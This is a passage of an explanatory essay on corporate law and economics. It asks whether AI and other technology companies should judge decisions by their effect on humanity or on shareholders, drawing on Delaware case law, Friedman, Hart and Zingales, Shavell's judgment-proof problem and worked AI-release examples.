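# Whether technology companies should judge decisions by their effect on humanity or on the company

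## What it means to judge a company's decision by its effect on humanity

A technology company can judge a decision by how it affects the company and its owners, or by how it affects everyone. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued over these two standards for about a century, at first about railroads and factories. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have revived the argument because their leaders say their products could endanger the public.

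The two standards often lead to the same decision, since people mostly pay for things that do them good. They differ when a product is profitable but may harm people who neither make it nor buy it. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is ready to release a powerful new product. Its managers expect a profit of $2 billion, and customers would gain another $1 billion beyond what they pay. Release also carries a 1% chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected harm of $5 billion. The company could pay at most the $50 billion it has, so its own expected loss from the accident is only $0.5 billion. Release is therefore worth $1.5 billion to the company, and managers who judge by that should go ahead. But release does $2 billion more harm than good when everyone is counted, shareholders included, so managers who judge by the effect on humanity should hold the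 product back.

The $4.5 billion of harm that the company would never pay for is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit of a company's activity that falls on others instead of the company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) illustrated this with a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a costlier, cleaner one. The owners keep all the extra profit from the dirty process, while the whole neighbourhood shares the smoke. A legislature can correct this by banning or taxing the process. If a law made the company in the example pay the full $5 billion, it would lose $3 billion by releasing the product, and the two standards would again lead to the same decision. Externalities can also be good. Research spreads knowledge to people who never pay for it, so companies tend to do too little of it. A company that had found a way to make dangerous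 products safer might keep the method secret to stay ahead of its rivals, although publishing it would do more good.

In the case before Laster, an investor sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The investor alleged that Meta had changed Facebook's algorithm to favour reshared posts after user engagement fell, and that internal memos described the result as "an angrier place". The investor also alleged that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, refused changes that would have reduced engagement. Laster assumed these allegations to be true, as judges do at that stage of a case. They resemble the release example, except that the harm is hard to quantify.

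A decision's effect on humanity is also hard to measure because it has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. If a rival would release an equally dangerous product a month later, much of the expected harm would happen even if the company held its own product back.

### Who decides, and whom they serve

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all incorporated in Delaware, the US state whose company law governs most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding legal document) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them, with or without cause. Officers such as the chief executive run the business from day to day, and the board normally hires and fires them.

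Some companies also have a controlling shareholder. The Delaware Code defines this as anyone with a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes and enough managerial power to exercise equivalent control. A shareholder can have control without owning most of the company. Zuckerberg held 13.6% of Meta's equity when Laster ruled, but he had majority control because most of his shares carried ten votes each.

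In the release example, the officers would probably make the first decision. The board could overrule them, and the shareholders could replace the board. A controlling shareholder could replace it alone. The people harmed by the accident would have no vote at any stage.

Directors manage other people's money, so they owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care. In the speech *Back to Basics*, Will (2026), another judge of the same Delaware court, says the purpose of that duty is long-term value for the shareholders. The interests of employees, customers or the environment "can be a means, but not an end." This is shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders, within the law. On Will's account, a board may hold back a dangerous product because an accident would ruin the company, but not purely for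 the sake of strangers at the shareholders' expense.

In practice, the business judgment rule gives directors more freedom than this suggests. Courts do not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its corporate law, puts the threshold for a breach of the duty of care at gross negligence, and adds that directors may never break the law to make a profit. A board would therefore be fairly safe in court whether it held the product back, citing lawsuits, regulation and reputation, or studied the risk and released the product anyway. The rule does not give directors a reason to put outsiders first in either case.

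### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that companies should put humanity first may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a company is allowed to consider harm beyond its own business, that it should, that the law requires it to, or that outsiders can trust it to.

The limits of directors' discretion determine whether a company may consider wider harm, but whether it should is a moral question, on which the economist Milton Friedman sided with profit. Neither answer settles whether the law requires it to. The investor in the Meta case argued that it does, because most shareholders own shares in many companies and directors who serve them must therefore avoid harming the economy as a whole. Laster dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that one company. *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026),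 an article in the *Southwestern Law Review*, finds "overwhelming" evidence that the law has always required modern business corporations to serve shareholders. It acknowledges that some scholars disagree, and that well before the Civil War American states granted charters only to companies that promised some public benefit, such as a turnpike or a bank.

People can easily mistake a rule that boards need not protect the public for a rule that they may not. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) finds the result in the Meta case unsurprising but objects that the broad wording of Laster's opinion might seem to cast doubt on what boards are free to do. People at least as often overlook that a board with full legal freedom to protect the public may still choose not to. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe one version of this, which they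 call "amoral drift", in which stock market pressure and directors' mistaken beliefs about their duties lead public companies to drop their social commitments over time.

The four claims are connected in one way, since doubts about trust can be a reason to narrow the permission. Will argues that a board becomes accountable to no one if it can defend any decision by pointing to some group that gained from it. That objection would stand even if everyone agreed that the public's interests matter as much as the shareholders'.

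### How much weight humanity gets

People who agree that a company should count humanity's interests may still disagree about how much weight to give them. The mildest version treats those interests as one factor among several. In the release example, shareholders gain $1.5 billion and everyone else loses $3.5 billion, after counting customers' gains and whatever compensation the company can pay. A board will release the product only if it counts each dollar of other people's loss as less than about 43 cents of shareholders' gain. Boards on either side of that threshold can truthfully say that they balanced the interests, so a duty to balance rules out very little unless it specifies the weights.

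A stronger version gives humanity's interests priority. The board first asks whether releasing the product would leave people as a whole worse off. If it would, the board doesn't release it, however profitable it might be. Among the options that pass this test, the board may choose the most profitable. This version needs a threshold of acceptable risk, because almost every useful product harms somebody, and a board that rejected every product with the slightest risk would release almost nothing.

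The most demanding version counts only the effect on humanity. Shareholders matter as much as anyone else but no more, and profit is useful only for what it lets the company do. This reverses Will's formula by making returns to investors the means and the public's welfare the end. Such a company would publish its safety method even if it lost its lead by doing so. It would also close down if others could do the same work better.

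*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) recounts how OpenAI has used language or rules that fit each of these versions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole." Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit. The mission is supposed to take priority in safety and security decisions, while the directors balance all three considerations in other decisions. The claim that OpenAI puts humanity first can therefore be true of some decisions but not others.

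"Humanity" is also wider than "stakeholders", the more common word in company law. Stakeholders are usually groups with some tie to the company, such as employees, customers and the surrounding community. A list of them would rarely include a person on another continent who has never heard of the company.

### Berle and Dodd

The dispute took its modern form during the Great Depression. In 1931 Adolf Berle, a corporate lawyer who taught at Columbia, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that managers hold their powers in trust for the shareholders. Large companies had come to be owned by scattered investors who could not see what managers were doing, and Berle wanted to stop managers from enriching themselves at the shareholders' expense.

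E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard Law School shared that aim but thought it unwise to insist that companies exist only for profit. *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (Dodd, 1932) argued that the law allows and encourages business mainly because it serves the community, and that railroads and other utilities already had duties to the public that limited their owners' gains. Dodd thought shareholders who had never seen the property they owned were unlikely to develop a spirit of public service, so in a large company it would have to come from the managers. He quoted Owen D. Young, an executive of General Electric, who felt obligations to workers, customers and the public as well as to investors. Legally, Dodd argued, if a company is a real institution and not merely a collection of shareholders, its managers serve the institution and can spend its money as a responsible professional would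 without betraying anyone's trust. Companies were in effect already doing this. The New York Telephone Company, for example, had given $233,000 to charity in three years, more than half of it for unemployment relief.

Dodd wrote that whether the idea would work was a different question from whether the law forbade it. He allowed that managers might be too close to investors to protect anyone else, and that irresponsible competitors might make it impractical to act in the public interest. He also acknowledged that serving groups with conflicting interests might be an impossible task that left managers with dangerous powers.

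Berle (1932) agreed that Dodd's argument was "not only sound but familiar" as economics and social theory, and said he had made it himself two years earlier. His objection was about enforcement, which Dodd had set aside. Berle argued that the men who controlled large companies did work that resembled government, but they did not think of themselves as governing, and nobody could make them act as if they were. If their duty to shareholders were weakened, their power would become, for practical purposes, absolute. Berle would not give up the emphasis on profit for shareholders until someone could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else." Without one, society would be handing economic power to its present holders "with a pious wish that something nice will come out of it all."

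In his reply, Berle defended the shareholders' claim largely by its effect on the public, which fits badly with his later reputation among many writers as the father of shareholder primacy. Between five and eight million Americans owned shares, and many millions more depended on them through insurance companies and savings banks. With their families they made up at least half the population, and if managers squandered their savings, the community would have to support them. Berle judged the *rule* by its effect on everyone and concluded that directors should not yet judge each *decision* that way. These views are consistent, but the case for them is weaker where few people own shares or where the harm falls mainly on people who own none.

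In his speech, Will repeats Berle's worry about unaccountable managers but draws a more permanent conclusion. Berle expected the law to recognise other claims as they became enforceable, and he looked forward to managers who answered to workers, customers and the community as well. Will would leave protecting those groups to environmental, labour and consumer law. That arrangement works only as well as the laws do, and a new technology can reach the public before legislators have written any that cover it.

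### Why AI companies revived the dispute

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces the renewed interest in corporate externalities to the risks of AI development. Leading AI companies announce the harm they could do, unlike polluters, who have usually played theirs down. The plainest example is the filing that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made on 26 October 2026 for a stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing told investors the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section on risks at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. The length proves little, since companies list every risk they can think of to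 protect themselves from lawsuits, but a warning about risks to humanity is more unusual.

The filing also shows how the same accident looks under each standard. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic warned its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents and "could adversely affect our business". That warning treats harm to the public as a cost to shareholders. In a letter in the same filing, the founders say they created the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic had said little about the risks to everyone else. The complaint describes the filing fairly, but such a filing is meant to inform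 investors, and securities law requires a company to disclose the risks to them.

Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond what insurers can cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), and that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position. The prospect of paying damages gives even a purely profit-minded board a reason to prevent ordinary harms. That reason weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what the company and its insurers could pay, because courts can't collect the rest and shareholders can lose no more than they invested. For harms that large, regulators or the company's own decision-makers have to provide protection before release.

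## The moral arguments for and against putting humanity first

If neither courts nor insurers can make a company pay for the worst harm it might do, that seems to be a reason for its managers to take that harm into account themselves. The best-known argument against asking managers to look beyond what the owners want is Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). It describes an executive as an employee of the company's owners, who usually want to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". On this view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is spending someone else's money. The shareholders pay if returns fall, the customers if prices rise, and the employees if wages fall. Any of them could have given the money to the cause directly, so the executive makes a difference only by spending it in a way they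 would not have chosen.

Friedman allowed several exceptions. A sole owner may give up profit for a good cause, because the money is the owner's own. A company set up to run a hospital or a school has no duty to seek profit. Managers may also pay for amenities in a town where the company is a large employer if this makes recruitment easier, though Friedman thought it hypocritical to call such spending social responsibility.

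The first two exceptions matter for AI companies because they show that the argument depends on what the owners want. If investors buy shares in a company that has told them it will put safety ahead of profit, a manager who does so is carrying out their wishes. Quietly dropping the commitment would misuse their money. Friedman's objection is much stronger against a manager who adopts a public purpose after investors have paid for something else. It also has some force against a controlling shareholder who puts a public purpose ahead of profit, because this gives up minority shareholders' returns too.

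Friedman compared an executive who spends money in this way to a government that levies a tax. But a tax takes something that belongs to the taxpayer, so the comparison holds only if the shareholders were entitled to the profit. If a factory saves $1 million by sending smoke over a neighbourhood and does $3 million of damage, one could equally say that it is taxing the neighbours for the shareholders' benefit. Friedman could answer that legislatures decide who is entitled to what, and that owners may keep whatever they earn lawfully. That answer works best where a legislature has considered the harm.

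### Nobody elected the executives

Friedman also objected on political grounds. Governments have separate bodies to impose taxes, spend the proceeds and settle disputes, and voters have some control over them. An executive who pursues social goals is "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist", though shareholders chose that person to run a business. Friedman thought that people who want companies to pursue such goals had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and were trying to get their way without one. The objection seems stronger when executives say they are acting for humanity, since they would be deciding for billions of people who disagree about what is good and cannot vote them out.

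However, executives who judge by profit also make decisions for the public. A company that releases a dangerous product exposes strangers to a risk they never voted for. Friedman defended markets on the ground that everyone in a voluntary exchange expects to benefit or can stay out of it, but the victims of an accident had no such choice. He accepted that unanimous consent is sometimes impossible and that people then have to decide through politics. But there may have been no vote on a new technology, in which case managers who hold a product back are not overruling anyone's decision.

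Restraint has drawbacks too, because a company that withholds a useful product overrides the people who wanted to buy it. The democratic objection is therefore most convincing when executives use a company to promote their own idea of a good society, and less convincing when they decline to take a risk that most people would refuse. Much of the American debate has been about the first case. *Citizen Corp* (2022), an article on corporate activism and democracy, describes supporters who see a newly responsible capitalism and critics who see opportunism and left-wing elitism among chief executives. It faults both for treating activism only as a question of corporate governance.

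Friedman also doubted that executives would know how to help society. His example was inflation, about which a manufacturing executive has no special knowledge. But a company's staff often understand the dangers of their own product better than any legislator does. Even so, knowing how likely an accident is does not settle how much risk the public should accept, and executives whose pay depends on a release have an incentive to believe it is safe. These are reasons to tell the public and its representatives about the risk early enough for them to act.

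### One objective or several

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen objects to the wider standard on logical grounds. He argues that nobody can maximise two things at once, so a manager with several objectives in effect has none. Suppose the owners tell a manager to make a product as profitable and as safe as possible. One design earns $10 million more and another is slightly safer. The manager cannot use that instruction to choose between them, and the owners cannot use it to judge the choice afterwards.

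Jensen thinks a company should maximise its total market value, and he justifies this by its effect on everyone. He argues that two centuries of economics imply that society does best when every company does this, provided there are no externalities or monopolies. Like Jensen, the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, objected to balancing the interests of shareholders against those of other groups. In 1997 it called the idea "unworkable" because boards would have no criterion for resolving conflicts between them, as Kahan and Rock recount in *The Emergence of Welfarist Corporate Governance* (2023).

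Jensen was arguing against stakeholder theory, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman set out in *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984). Freeman defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect or is affected by the achievement of a company's objectives. This is broad enough to include a stranger who would be harmed by an accident. Freeman argued that a company depends on the cooperation of many groups and that its managers should create value for all of them. In a 1988 essay, Freeman and William Evan added Immanuel Kant's moral premise that people are ends in themselves, so a company may not treat them merely as a means to its shareholders' profit.

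Freeman usually answers Jensen's objection by saying that managers should look for decisions that serve several groups at once instead of assuming a conflict. This is often possible. A safer factory, for example, may keep its workers longer and save the owners money. This approach helps less when every choice leaves some group worse off, as when a company must decide whether to release a profitable but dangerous product.

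Directors who serve shareholders can use financial methods to compare a dollar today with a dollar in ten years. In *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics*, Miller (2025) argues that stakeholder theory needs the concepts and methods of welfare economics, the study of how choices affect the wellbeing of everyone concerned, before it can be intellectually respectable. Defenders of the theory could meet this demand at least roughly. Government agencies already put a dollar value on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and a company could do the same and publish the values it uses.

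Jensen's logic does not show that the single objective has to be market value, since the welfare of humanity is also a single objective. A company can also maximise profit subject to a limit on the harm it may cause, as law-abiding companies already do with legal limits. Jensen's argument is therefore a strong objection to a vague duty to balance interests, but hardly an objection to a rule against releasing any product above a stated level of risk. The claim that market value serves society also assumes that there are no externalities, so it can't settle a dispute about them.

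A better reason to prefer market value is that anyone can look up a share price. Nobody can observe the welfare of humanity, so managers could claim to have served it whatever they did. Executive pay gives some grounds for this worry. Kahan and Rock cite a study by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who found that more than half of the 100 largest listed American companies tied part of their chief executive's pay in 2020 to measures of stakeholders' interests. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubted that these arrangements helped stakeholders more than they helped executives.

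### Whether liability brings the two standards together

Defenders of the company standard can argue that the two standards will lead to the same decisions as long as courts make companies pay for the harm they do. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that this fails when defendants cannot pay everything they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability the same as one that leads to $30,000.

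Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the defendant's assets. Society does best when the defendant minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But when *y* is smaller than *h*, a defendant who must pay for any accident and cares only about expected wealth will minimise *x + p(x)y*, and so take too little care. The defendant may also take up an activity that is not worth its risk. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

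A larger version of the earlier release example brings out how much depends on the chance of an accident. An AI company worth $1 trillion expects to earn $40 billion from releasing a model, and users would gain another $100 billion beyond what they pay. There is a 1% chance that the model will cause $50 trillion of harm, which makes the expected harm $500 billion. The company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it has, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion. It gains $30 billion by releasing the model, while society as a whole loses $360 billion. The results change sharply if the chance is higher or lower than 1%:

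| Chance of the disaster | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $39 billion | $90 billion |
| 0.28% | $37.2 billion | zero |
| 1% | $30 billion | −$360 billion |
| 4% | zero | −$1,860 billion |
| 10% | −$60 billion | −$4,860 billion |

The two standards conflict only when the chance is between 0.28% and 4%. Below that range both favour release, and above it both oppose it. An executive and a critic who agree completely about whose interests matter can therefore still disagree about release. If the executive believes the chance is 0.1%, they can sincerely say that release is good for humanity, while a critic who believes it is 1% thinks release would be a disaster on average.

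Disagreements of this size are common. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. These estimates cover all AI over many decades, so they don't apply to a single release. But the eightfold gap suggests that well-informed people could easily end up on opposite sides of the 0.28% line.

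Changing to a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was careless, does not remove the problem. Shavell finds that this rule encourages more care, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. But if the 1% risk remains after every reasonable precaution, the AI company would owe nothing if the accident happened. It would keep the full $40 billion and have slightly more reason to release the model.

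Compulsory insurance would work better in principle, because an insurer that covered the full $50 trillion of harm would charge about $500 billion, and the company would drop the release. But no insurer could pay $50 trillion, which is more than a third of the world's annual output. Shavell also warns that a fully insured company may become careless if its insurer can't observe its precautions. Shavell (2005) considers requiring anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to hold a minimum level of assets. A minimum of $50 trillion would keep every company out, including those whose products were worth the risk.

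In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have led to a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. The company would then pay for the risk of the disaster while it still had the money. If the release in the example had a 10% chance of such a near miss, an award of more than $300 billion would make the release unprofitable. But to set the award, the court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, which is the point in dispute.

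Regulators can require precautions before release, so they don't depend on collecting damages afterwards. Shavell notes that regulators must know which precautions to require, and that a company which complies still does not pay for the risk that remains. The appeal to law therefore works well for harms a company can afford to pay for or that regulators understand. For larger and less familiar harms, managers still have to decide what to do.

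### The duty not to harm

A more direct argument for restraint starts from a duty that most people accept, which is not to expose strangers to grave danger for one's own gain. A passenger in a hurry can't authorise a taxi driver to drive along the pavement, because the passenger has no right to endanger pedestrians either. Likewise, if shareholders may not endanger strangers for their own gain, they cannot permit their managers to do it for them, and no contract between shareholders and managers can cancel the duty that both owe to strangers. This argument accepts Friedman's premise that managers are the owners' agents. The duty may even be part of the "ethical custom" that he expected companies to follow, although he did not explain what that included.

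The duty not to endanger others cannot forbid every risk, since drivers and airlines endanger strangers every day. People have reason to accept those risks because most of them also benefit from the traffic, and insurers can usually compensate the injured. But the victims of a catastrophe may have gained nothing from the product, and nobody could compensate them. The duty is therefore clearest for severe and irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk, though it doesn't set an exact threshold.

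The duty not to harm also differs from the standard of judging decisions by their total effect. If the chance of disaster in the AI example were 0.2%, the expected harm would be $100 billion and society would have a net gain of $40 billion from release. Someone who counts total effects would approve, but someone who stresses the duty not to harm might object that users' gains do not justify exposing strangers to a disaster. In other cases the duty requires less than the total-effect standard. It may require a company to hold back a dangerous model, but it does not require it to publish a safety method that would make other companies' models less dangerous.

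### What shareholders want besides money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders care only about money. They point out that many people pay more for fair trade coffee or an electric car. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage would presumably want a company they own to do the same.

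Friedman argued that companies should earn the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when making money and doing good can be separated, as with corporate donations to charity. But some harm is inseparable from the way a company earns its profit, and nobody can undo it later at the same cost. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders worried about these killings could donate their dividends to gun control campaigns, but it may be much more effective for Walmart not to sell the magazines. The case for restraint is even stronger when the harm is permanent, because no donation can reverse it.

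They propose that shareholders vote on such questions, and they work out when a vote would favour the cleaner choice. Suppose a company can choose a dirty method that earns more but does damage *d* to outsiders, or a clean method that does none. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means caring only about money and 1 means treating a dollar of damage to others like a dollar of lost profit. The shareholder votes as if their vote will decide the matter, and feels responsible for a share of the damage in proportion to their shareholding. The dirty method is then worth its profit minus λ*d* to the shareholder, multiplied by the fraction of the company they own. The clean method is worth its profit multiplied by the same fraction, which cancels out. The clean method wins the vote if the median shareholder's weight satisfies

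λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ *d*

If the dirty method earns $150 and does $60 of damage while the clean method earns $100, the median weight on that damage must exceed 50/60, or about 83%, for the clean method to be chosen.

The condition also applies to the AI example. At a 1% chance of disaster, the company gains $30 billion from release, while outsiders lose $390 billion, net of users' gains and the company's expected payments. The required weight is only about 8%, so even fairly selfish shareholders would vote to hold the model back. At a 0.3% chance, the company gains $37 billion and outsiders lose $47 billion, and the required weight rises to about 79%. A small change in the estimated risk can affect the vote more than a large difference in how much shareholders care about others.

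Hart and Zingales also explain how selfish buyers can override shareholders who do care. Suppose a clean company is worth $100 and would be worth $150 if it turned dirty. A buyer can offer $120, make the company dirty and gain $30. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will almost certainly not determine the outcome, so they sell, even if most would have voted against the change. A buyer who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for it and would end up with a company worth $100. Because of this asymmetry, stock market pressure produces amoral drift. Hart and Zingales add that modern American takeover defences usually force buyers to win a vote, which weakens the effect.

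If rivals' dirty methods push the price below the cost of clean production, a company can stay clean only by closing. But competition also reduces the profit it would give up by closing, so in Hart and Zingales's model its shareholders need less concern for others to vote to close. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers and workers who want the company to survive may see it differently.

Hart and Zingales's proposal is limited in how well it can serve humanity because only shareholders vote. A harm to people whom shareholders do not care about counts for nothing, however large it is. Hart and Zingales also assume that shareholders feel responsible for what their company does but not for harm it fails to prevent, so shareholders might vote against a dangerous release without voting to share a safety method. They concede that if shareholders' moral views differ enough, voting may work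 so badly that market value is the better objective.

### Who would apply the wider standard, and how well

Kahan and Rock, two law professors at New York University, make the most thorough criticism of such proposals. They use "welfarism" to mean attempts to make companies account for their externalities through pressure from shareholders and others, and distinguish three forms. Under portfolio welfarism, a company should protect its shareholders' other investments. Under shareholder welfarism, Hart and Zingales's view, it should also consider what shareholders care about besides money. Under direct social welfarism, it should put society's welfare ahead of shareholders' interests, which comes closest to putting humanity first. A later version of their paper appeared in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* as *Corporate Governance Welfarism*.

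Portfolio welfarism, the idea behind the lawsuit against Meta that Laster dismissed, can favour restraint. In the AI example, the owners gain $30 billion from release, and the company does not pay for $490 billion of the expected harm. If more than about 6% of that harm fell on the owners' other investments, release would make them poorer, and selfish investors would have a reason to prevent it.

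But the interests of diversified investors can also conflict with the public's. Kahan and Rock describe an industry of five companies that can each produce a lot or a little. Each company is worth 60 if all five produce a lot and 100 if all five produce a little, so cutting output raises the industry's total value from 300 to 500. Someone who owns shares in all five would prefer the lower output, but customers would get less and pay more. A rule requiring companies to serve diversified owners would encourage them to behave like a cartel. The benefits and harms to the public can be hard to tell apart. For example, airlines that offer fewer flights may reduce pollution and raise fares at the same time.

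The same example shows why restraint may be hard to sustain. If four companies cut their output for the sake of diversified shareholders and the fifth is privately owned, the fifth can produce a lot and be worth 140, while each of the others is worth only 80. The more companies cut their output, the more an investor can earn from one that does not. Even diversified investors may want to invest in it. Kahan and Rock imagine a private fund that earns 1% above the market rate but costs diversified investors 1.5% through its effect on their other holdings. These investors would prefer that the fund did not exist, but if others will finance it anyway, each is better off investing too.

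Kahan and Rock add that all three forms work best in companies with many small owners. Suppose a safety measure reduces a company's value by 1%. An investor with $1,000 in the company loses $10, while a founder with $100 billion in it loses $1 billion, and both benefit equally from a safer world. The founder may care more about safety than the small investor, but has far more to lose by acting on it. Pressure from public-spirited shareholders is therefore least reliable in companies that a founder controls.

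Their other main objection is that if voters and legislators can't agree on what to do about a social problem, it is unclear why shareholders or directors would do any better. Direct social welfarism seems most exposed to this objection because it extends a company's concern to everyone "alive or yet to be born" and assumes some agreement on what would benefit them. Its supporters can reply that people who disagree about almost everything else still agree that companies should not cause mass deaths. That reply addresses disagreements about values, but the AI example shows that people with the same values can still reach opposite conclusions when they disagree about the chance of disaster. A company that puts humanity first still needs someone to estimate that chance, preferably someone who would not profit from a low estimate.

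Kahan and Rock doubt that welfarism will change how companies operate very much, but they reject the view that it distracts people from political reform. They think it may eventually make regulation easier to pass. They cite an experiment by the legal scholar Hajin Kim that offers modest support. Kim taught some online workers that companies should only maximise profit, and others that companies can and should care about society. Those taught the profit rule were less likely to sign a real petition against Amazon.

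## What the ordinary duty of directors requires and allows

A director of a Delaware company who accepts the moral case for restraint still has to seek long-term value for the shareholders, unless the certificate of incorporation changes that duty. Laster reasons that a company keeps its shareholders' capital indefinitely and has no end date, so its directors should not favour quick profits over larger ones later. They may spend heavily now for a return many years away, or sell or close the business if that is worth more than carrying on.

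Lawyers distinguish this standard of conduct, which describes what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which a court uses to decide whether they did it. The standard of conduct is strict about the aim directors must pursue, but courts usually review their decisions under the lenient business judgment rule. This difference gives directors who care about the public most of their freedom to act on that concern.

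### Henry Ford's dividends

The best-known statement of the aim comes from a Michigan lawsuit. In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. The company had paid $41 million in special dividends in the previous few years. Henry Ford announced that the company would pay no more, although it had just earned about $60 million in a year. He planned to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. He said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. The Dodges, who had started making cars of their own, sued for a larger dividend.

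In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay shareholders about $19 million in dividends. It held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not replace it. The court also overturned a lower court's order that had blocked Ford from building a new plant, because judges are not business experts.

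Ford lost on the dividend largely because of his own testimony, which suggested that the shareholders had made enough and should be content with what he chose to give them. He could have argued that cheaper cars would attract more customers and eventually increase profits. The court would probably have left that judgment to him, as it did with the plant.

*Dodge v. Ford* does not bind Delaware's courts. In *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008), the legal scholar Lynn Stout argued that the court didn't need its remark about profit to decide the case, because the dispute was really about how the majority owner treated minority shareholders. That is a fair criticism of the case as a precedent, but Delaware judges have since applied a similar principle in disputes where it affected the result.

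### How much courts leave to directors

In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball club complained that the club was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. According to the shareholder, Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case, reasoning that a declining neighbourhood might eventually reduce attendance and the value of the ballpark. The court did not require proof that this would happen, or even that Wrigley had been thinking of the club's profits.

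A technology company could make the same kind of argument more easily. Laster writes that directors whose company becomes a "pariah" by harming the wider economy will not create lasting value for shareholders, so they can and should consider such harm. A board could rely on this to delay a product for a year of testing, turn away a dangerous customer or publish its safety research, even at great expense, as long as it honestly believed that the company would benefit in the end.

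The belief has to be honest because directors may otherwise have to pay damages. Delaware lets a company use its certificate to excuse directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but it does not let them excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Directors who deliberately pursue the wrong aim may be acting in bad faith. Meta's directors invoked such a clause in the case before Laster, who replied that it would not have protected them if they had been serving the wrong interests. By the same reasoning, it might not protect directors who knowingly sacrificed shareholders' returns for humanity's sake.

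Suppose two boards each hold back a product that would earn $1.5 billion. One board records in its minutes that an accident could destroy customers' trust and bring harsh regulation. The other records that release would be better for shareholders over any period but worse for humanity. A court would almost certainly leave the first decision alone, but the second board's minutes would provide much of the evidence against it. Directors therefore have a strong incentive to describe public-spirited decisions as good business, whatever their real motives, and this makes it harder for outsiders to learn how a board would act if safety and profit clearly conflicted.

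### When the company is for sale

Directors' best argument for considering people other than shareholders is that doing so benefits the company in the long run, but they lose that argument in a cash sale. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court said in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* that a board resisting a takeover could consider the effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community. The court later limited this in a case about the cosmetics company Revlon.

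Pantry Pride, controlled by the investor Ron Perelman, had made a hostile bid for Revlon. Revlon defended itself by buying back 10 million of its shares, mostly with notes, a form of company debt. The notes then lost value. As the bidding rose, Pantry Pride offered $56.25 a share and said it would top any rival. The board instead accepted $57.25 from Forstmann Little, a private equity firm that also promised to support the value of the notes. In return, the board gave Forstmann an option on valuable assets and other protections that would have ended the auction.

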